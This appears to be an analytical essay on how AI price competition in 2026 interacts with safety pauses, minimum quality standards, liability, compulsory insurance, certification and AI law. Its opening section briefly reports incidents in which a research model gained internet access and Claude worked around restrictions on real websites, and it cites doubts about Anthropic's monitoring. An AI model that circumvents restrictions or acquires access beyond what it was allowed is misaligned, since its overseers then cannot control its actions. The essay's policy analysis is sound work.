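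On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Since then, OpenAI has trained such models without live internet access and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

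OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna two days into that second pause. It could stop work on its most advanced models while still selling less advanced ones and cutting their prices.

In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes how Claude had acted on real websites, often by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the effects minimal.

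Later that month METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning harmful behavior that their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because of their training or safeguards. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." METR also saw material that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. Customers see less than METR did, so they could hardly have rewarded Anthropic for better monitoring.

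On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would unilaterally delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved. Smaller research projects continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

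### What explains the timing?

| Date in 2026 | Prices and products | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| July 24 | Opus 5 arrives at the old Opus price | Its hacking filters step in less often than Fable 5's |
| Late July | OpenAI cuts the prices of Luna and Terra | |
| August | Anthropic drops the Sonnet 5 price increase | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 keeps its list price | Anthropic adjusts its safety interventions |
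| September 22 | Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive | OpenAI has paused work on its most capable models, and Opus 5.5 gets stronger biology safeguards |
| October | | Anthropic cuts off internet access in evaluations, and METR publishes its review |
| November 30 | | Anthropic delays training and general releases |

The pauses became more frequent after July, which suggests that falling prices did not quickly make developers less cautious. This does not prove that price competition helps safety, because several other things changed at the same time.

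Incidents explain two of the measures well. OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's October restrictions both followed models doing something they were not supposed to do. But Amodei said no incident had prompted the November delay.

Government pressure worked in both directions. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for a restriction, labeling it a supply-chain risk after it sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic lists the dispute among the risks to investors. In November, however, Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that the midterm elections had made strong AI laws much more likely. This could have encouraged Anthropic to act at the end of that month, but OpenAI's pauses came before the vote.

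Anthropic's share sale could have affected its prices and its caution. The company submitted a draft filing on June 1 (Anthropic, 2026), so it had reasons all summer to show investors growing sales and a clean safety record. It announced the training delay only after setting its share price. But OpenAI, which does not plan to list its shares before 2027, made similar price cuts and also paused.

Rising capability fits more of the events than any other explanation. Better small models let developers sell the abilities of last spring's models for much less, and stronger unreleased models gave them more to worry about. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to control in internal tests. METR's review also supports this explanation.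 If limited ability was the main reason the risk was low in July, the risk would grow with ability unless safeguards improved.

Price competition directly explains the price cuts, and it probably also influenced safeguards that annoy customers. Mowshowitz partly blames Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter on Fable's data retention rules, and the company added privacy features for businesses in September. These changes don't necessarily make a model less safe, since a more accurate filter is better for everyone, but customers notice false alarms and stored data much sooner than a missed attack.

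The companies lost few current sales by pausing training, because all their existing models stayed on the market. Price competition would matter more in a decision to withdraw a model, since its customers could switch to a rival the same day.

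## Can standards, liability or certification keep safety from falling?

A minimum safety standard can stop suppliers from winning customers by cutting safety work. Liability can make developers count the harm they do to third parties, and certification can help buyers recognize a safer model and pay more for it. All three work best on companies that officials can find and that have something to lose, a description that fits premium developers better than the publishers and hosts of open-weight models. In late 2026, the strictest legal duties in Europe and the United States also apply to models trained with more computing power than many cheap models used.

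### Minimum standards when quality is hidden

In Akerlof's car market, quality ranged evenly from 0 to 2, buyers valued each car at one and a half times its quality, and nobody traded. A minimum standard can make trade possible. If the law bans cars with quality below 0.5, the price can settle at 1.50. Owners of cars between 0.5 and 1.5 then sell, and the average car sold has a quality of 1, which buyers value at 1.50. If the minimum is two thirds, every legal car can sell at a price of 2. Raising the minimum further would only ban cars that would otherwise have sold.

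In 1979, Leland showed that standards can help in many markets with hidden quality. According to a summary by Healthcare Economist, they help most when buyers care a lot about quality, demand responds little to price and better quality is cheap to provide. Leland's main model implies that a low minimum standard is always better than none. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, found that whether it is better depends on suppliers' costs, and that hidden quality alone does not justify a standard.

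Shapiro found that a standard also makes it cheaper for a developer to earn trust, because a cheater saves less. In the earlier example, a model cost $3 to supply with safety work and $2 without it. If the law requires half of that work, a cheater saves 50 cents instead of $1, and the premium needed to keep a developer honest falls from 10 cents to 5.

But the cheapest legal model is now safer too, so the careful developer has less extra safety to sell. If the required half is worth 75 cents to customers, the cheapest model sells for $2.50 and the careful one for at most $3.25. If customers would take five periods to notice a cut in the remaining work, the honest price is $3.31, which is above that limit. If they would notice within one period, it falls to $3.05, which is below it. A standard is therefore most useful for the safety work that customers are slowest to check, since reputation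 can sustain the rest.

The case for a standard is also stronger when buyers don't know who made a product. McQuade, Salant and Winfree (2009), in *Markets with Untraceable Goods of Unknown Quality*, found that minimum standards improve welfare in markets for goods such as fruit, where a careful producer improves a reputation it shares with all its rivals. Customers whose software sends each request to the cheapest host are in a similar position to fruit buyers.

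### How a standard affects the best product

Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, found that a minimum quality standard can raise the quality even of products that already meet it. If one of two competing sellers has to improve its cheaper product to meet the standard, the products become more alike and price competition increases. The higher-quality seller then improves its own product to restore some of the difference.

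Alvisi (2000), in *Quality Choice, Fixed Costs and Equilibrium in Models of Vertical Differentiation*, gives the revenue formulas needed to calculate the size of this effect. Without a standard, the two sellers choose the qualities of about 0.253 and 0.048 that appeared earlier. If the cheap seller's quality is L, the better seller's best choice H satisfies

4(4H² − 3HL + 2L²) = (4H − L)³

The table shows what happens as the standard rises.

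| Minimum standard | Best quality | Price of the best product | Better seller's profit | Cheap seller's profit | Share of people who buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.253 | 0.108 | 0.0244 | 0.0015 | 79% |
| 0.06 | 0.255 | 0.104 | 0.0225 | 0.0014 | 80% |
| 0.09 | 0.262 | 0.094 | 0.0171 | 0.0004 | 82% |
| 0.10 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.0313 | Leaves the market | 50% |

A modest minimum quality standard of 0.06 forces the cheap seller to raise its quality by a quarter, while the higher-quality seller raises its own by less than 1 percent. Buyers get better products at lower prices, and the higher-quality seller loses 8 percent of its profit. Once the standard passes about 0.096, twice the quality the cheap seller would have chosen without a standard, that seller can no longer break even and leaves the market. The remaining seller then lowers its quality and raises its price, and many people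 stop buying.

A standard leads the premium developer to raise its quality only if the cheap seller sets its own price. If hosts sell the commodity model at cost, the premium developer keeps its quality at 0.25, as in the first worked example. A standard that raised the commodity tier's quality from 0.05 to 0.06 would then cut the premium developer's profit by about 13 percent.

These calculations assume that buyers value everything the standard requires. But many AI safeguards mostly protect people other than the buyer, and requiring them can help a premium developer that already uses them. Suppose every host has to run a filter that costs 10 cents per million tokens and is worth 2 cents to customers. The price floor rises by 10 cents, and the premium model's quality lead shrinks by 2 cents because competing models now have the filter too. A premium developer that already ran the filter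 can therefore charge 8 cents more, which covers most of the filter's cost.

### Per-use costs and developers in the middle

The benefits are weaker when higher quality makes each unit cost more to produce, a case Crampes and Hollander analyzed in 1995. Ecchia and Lambertini, in *Full vs Partial Market Coverage with Minimum Quality Standards*, calculate the best standard for society in such a market. In one version, the standard raises the lower quality from 0.199 to 0.282 and the higher one from 0.410 to 0.455. The high-quality seller loses 40 percent of its profit, while the low-quality seller earns slightly more. The share of people who buy falls from 62 to 59 percent because the required quality makes every unit more expensive. Society as a whole gains less than 1 percent.

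With three sellers instead of two, a minimum quality standard can lower the quality of the best product rather than raise it. *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition* (Pezzino, 2006) describes a 1998 study by Scarpa in which three sellers compete on price. When a standard raises the lowest quality, the middle seller improves its product to stay ahead, although this brings it closer to the best one. The top seller responds by lowering its quality to save money, and average quality falls.

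In Pezzino's own model, sellers choose how much to supply instead of what to charge, as AI companies partly do when they reserve chips years ahead. A minimum standard then leads the top seller to raise its quality very slightly and the middle one to lower its quality. Average quality rises, but all three sellers earn less. *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti, 2000) finds that a mild standard in a two-seller market of this kind leaves society worse off overall. The theory therefore doesn't reliably predict that a minimum standard will make the best AI models safer. It predicts more firmly that developers in the middle will come under pressure, because the cheap products competing with theirs will improve and they will have little profit to spend on improving their own.

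All of these economic models also assume that sellers obey the rules. *Minimum quality standard regulation* cites estimates that about 20 percent of American child care centers and 27 percent of California's nursing homes violated their quality standards. It finds that with imperfect compliance, a standard can widen the quality gap and raise prices relative to quality. Compliance may be harder to check for AI hosts than for nursing homes, because a host could switch off a safety filter between inspections without any visible change in its service.

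### Why a weak rule can make products less safe

A government can regulate the developer of a general AI model, the businesses that adapt it, or both. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that weak rules that apply only to the businesses can reduce safety.

In their simplest setup, a developer first brings an AI model to some level of safety, and a business then raises that level further. Suppose the product earns $1 million times its final safety level, and the two split the revenue equally. Each pays $1 million times the square of the safety it adds. Without rules, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5 and each side makes $187,500.

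Now suppose the law requires the business to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.4, which is below the product's current level of 0.5. The developer can now do no safety work, knowing that the business has to reach 0.4 by itself. The business will still do so, because it makes $40,000 and would make nothing if it gave up. The developer's profit rises to $200,000, and the product's safety falls to 0.4.

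With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that such a minimum exists whenever the two sides share the revenue and costs rise with the square of the safety each side adds. The harmful range is narrower when the developer's share is small. The publisher of a free open-weight model may receive no share, so it has little safety work to withdraw. The danger is greatest for businesses that build on premium models.

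Rules for both the developer and the business can do better. If the developer has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the business has to bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each side's profit rises to $250,000. They could not rely on a voluntary agreement, because once the developer had supplied 0.5, the business would make more by adding only 0.25, leaving the developer with $125,000. Laufer and colleagues suggest this could explain why some companies ask for regulation.

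The result depends on the developer deciding first and being able to rely on the business to make up any shortfall in safety. In Tsoy's model, weak rules don't backfire. Neither model includes harm from deliberate misuse.

### Making developers pay for harm to others

Liability applies to harm whether or not customers care about it. The safeguard in the earlier example cost $30 and prevented $100 of harm, $90 of it to third parties. A developer that had to compensate those third parties would save money by adding the safeguard, even if a cheap rival had taken away all its pricing power.

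Liability fails to keep safety up if the developer cannot pay for the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes companies whose assets are smaller than the harm they could cause. Suppose a safety program costing $20 million a year would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year, so society gains more than the program costs. A developer with $10 billion would pay for it. A developer with $1 billion can lose no more than that, so the program would reduce its expected liability by only $5 million a year. The program is financially worthwhile only for a developer with at least $4 billion.

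A developer needs fewer assets to have reason to run the safety program if courts hold it liable only when it was careless. Running the program would then let it avoid all liability instead of half, so a developer with $2 billion would run it. Shavell preferred this rule for injurers who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. But the court has to know what a careful developer would have done, and for new dangers there may be no accepted practice to compare the developer's conduct with.

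Victims also have to identify the company responsible. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call an injurer who never reaches court a "disappearing defendant." If victims could trace only one disaster in ten to the right model, even a developer with $10 billion would save just $5 million by running the program. Courts could multiply the damages by ten to make up for the cases they miss, but that would persuade only a developer with at least $40 billion to run it. A foreign developer may have no assets that a local court can seize, and someone who runs an open-weight model at home may leave no trace.

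Even customers with a good claim may not bring it. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) studies AI legal services, many of them offered by young companies with little money. These companies often limit their liability in their terms of service. Their users usually couldn't afford a lawyer in the first place, so they can't easily sue over bad advice.

### Could compulsory insurance solve the problem?

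An insurer that covers the full $10 billion would charge at least $100 million a year without the safety program and $50 million with it. Spending $20 million on the program would therefore save the developer $50 million in premiums, however few assets it had. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the law has to require such insurance, because a company that cannot pay for a disaster has no reason to insure against one. It cites evidence from environmental accidents that this problem occurs and that compulsory insurance can reduce it.

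Insurance gives a developer a reason to run the safety program only if the insurer can see whether the developer runs it. Otherwise, the insurer has to charge developers the same premium whether or not they run the program. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, notes that insurance then weakens the incentive to be careful. Insurers would also have trouble setting the first premiums because they know little about how often AI causes disasters.

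Compulsory insurance would be hardest on small developers. A $50 million premium would add less than 4 cents per million tokens for a developer that handled all of OpenRouter's traffic. A developer with a hundredth of that volume would have to add about $3.57 per million tokens, several times the price of a commodity model. Shavell warns that such requirements can shut out companies with few assets even when their work is worth more than the harm it causes.

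*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes to treat frontier AI developers much like operators of nuclear plants. A developer would have to carry insurance and pay for a catastrophe even if it had not been careless, up to a limit well above what it could afford without insurance. The developer alone would be liable, which would keep legal costs and premiums down. The publisher of an open-weight model would therefore be liable for any catastrophe that hosts or users caused with it. Insurers might refuse to cover that risk, in which case the most capable developers would have to stop publishing their weights.

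### What makes a certificate worth paying for?

Certification is a milder remedy, because cheap models without a certificate can stay on the market. In the earlier example, customers valued a careful developer's model at $3.50 and a careless one's at $2. If half of all developers are careful and a certifier passes only them, they can charge $3.50, which is 50 cents above their costs, so they would pay up to 50 cents for the certificate.

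A certificate loses value quickly when certifiers make mistakes. If the certifier also passes one in five careless developers, a certified model is worth $3.25 on average. If a careless developer can try three equally strict certifiers, it has a 49 percent chance of passing at least one. A certified model is then worth about $3.01, which barely covers the cost of being careful. Competition between certifiers can therefore undermine a certificate even if none of them lowers its standards, and vehicle inspectors did lower theirs to keep customers.

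Developers are also likely to choose tests that give buyers little information. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) found that simple pass-or-fail certificates tend to dominate when sellers choose the test. A public authority could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass, which could also reduce spending on testing.

Certification also depends on how certifiers are paid. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies a proposal in which AI companies must hire a private regulator licensed by the government. Paying these regulators for each unsafe company they catch can fail, because if companies behave well whenever their regulator is good, a good regulator catches nobody and earns nothing. Suppose instead that the government pays $3 million per company unless the regulator misses unsafe behavior, and that good testing costs $1 million.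 A good regulator then makes $2 million per company, while one that does no testing is soon caught and makes nothing. This works only if the government can discover what the regulator missed.

Certification could help mid-tier developers the most. A trusted certificate would let a newcomer charge more before it has built a reputation. A certificate for a published model is less informative, because a host or user can change the model afterward. For the commodity tier, certifiers would have to test each host's service and repeat the tests unannounced. Certification doesn't give customers a reason to pay for safety that protects strangers, so large buyers or governments would have to require certification.

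### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Developers must document how they trained and tested a model, give information to businesses that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Those that publish a model's weights under a free and open license are exempt from the first two duties.

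The exemption does not cover models that pose what the act calls systemic risk. The act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers of such models with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The act is mainly a disclosure rule, because it sets no minimum level of safety. New York's similar RAISE Act, signed in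 December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Also in December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Many providers must pass a security assessment and register before launch. A national standard used for this requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of harmless ones.

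| Law | Which models it covers | Treatment of open weights | Effect on the commodity tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | Partly exempt below that level | Light duties for most |
| California | Above 10²⁶ operations | No exemption | Little or none |
| New York, from 2027 | The largest models | No exemption | Little or none |
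| China | Public services in mainland China | No exemption for such services | Full duties at home, none for exported weights |

China's standard is the closest of these to a minimum quality standard for cheap models. But much of it concerns political and other forbidden content, and it doesn't cover hosts abroad.

Europe has also revised its product liability directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. People can claim compensation for injury or damage to their property without proving that the maker was careless. They can often claim from the importer or the maker's representative instead if the maker is outside the EU. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for that product. Nobody yet knows whether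 a court would call a model defective because it helped a criminal.

### Do the thresholds reach cheap models?

Training DeepSeek's V3, one of the most widely hosted open-weight models of 2025, took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. The estimate is based on DeepSeek's reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, with roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token.

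Larger open-weight models may exceed the EU's computing-power threshold, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. But computing power is becoming a less reliable measure of danger, because better methods and distillation let developers reach the same capability with less of it. A model below the thresholds today could be as capable as one that exceeded them when lawmakers set them.

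Changes made after release are another gap. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its new developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less than that, so a company that does so generally has no duty to test the result for dangers, though criminal law still applies to anyone who misuses it.

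The laws therefore do little to stop the cheapest suppliers from skimping on safety. They may still keep premium developers from cutting back, because a developer that has published a safety plan can no longer quietly drop it when prices fall. Compliance costs such a company very little. A $10 million program would be about 0.06 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

### Should governments restrict open weights?

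The main argument for restricting the release of model weights is that nobody can recall them once they are published or ensure that their safeguards stay in place. A standard that applies after release comes too late, so some people want governments to require tests before publication or to forbid the release of the most dangerous models.

American policy has so far favored open models. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, concluded that there was too little evidence to justify restricting them. It recommended that the government watch for dangers and prepare to act. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged American companies to publish open models. The plan's supporters argue that open models help researchers and small businesses, and that without American ones the world will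 build on Chinese ones.

Some proposals target Chinese models instead. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology. Such a ban could stop American hosts from selling Chinese models, but it could hardly stop a criminal from downloading one. An American rule against publishing weights would still leave Chinese developers free to publish theirs.

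A ban would also barely change the lowest price for most tasks at first, because Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna already cost slightly less per token than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. That price could rise later if Anthropic and OpenAI no longer had to compete with open models.

### Who gains from strict rules?

A standard can hurt or help premium developers, depending on how strict it is. In the calculation above, a mild standard costs the better seller 8 percent of its profit. One strict enough to drive out the cheap seller raises that profit by 28 percent compared with no standard, while the share of people who buy drops to half. An established developer could therefore oppose mild rules and support strict ones, and it could truthfully describe the strict ones as safer. Leland found that standards are likely to be too high when an industry sets its own.

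Removing bad suppliers can hurt customers. In *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2018) studied markets in which some sellers charge for a skill they don't have. Standards and disclosure rules both drove these sellers out, but customers ended up worse off because the remaining sellers faced less competition. They assumed that the skill was scarce, so honest sellers could not easily replace the ones who left. That assumption fits the market for the best AI models better than the commodity tier, where many hosts can take over a rival's customers. Their analysis also leaves out harm to third parties, which is the main reason to regulate cheap AI models.

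Exempting small developers protects competition, but it leaves out many of the suppliers that set the price floor. Public testing could ease this conflict. If a government body such as CAISI did pre-release testing of every open-weight model likely to be widely used, taxpayers would bear the fixed cost that small developers cannot spread over many sales. Developers would pay only to fix the problems found. Foreign developers could still refuse to take part, but a government could refuse to buy their models and bar domestic hosts from offering them.
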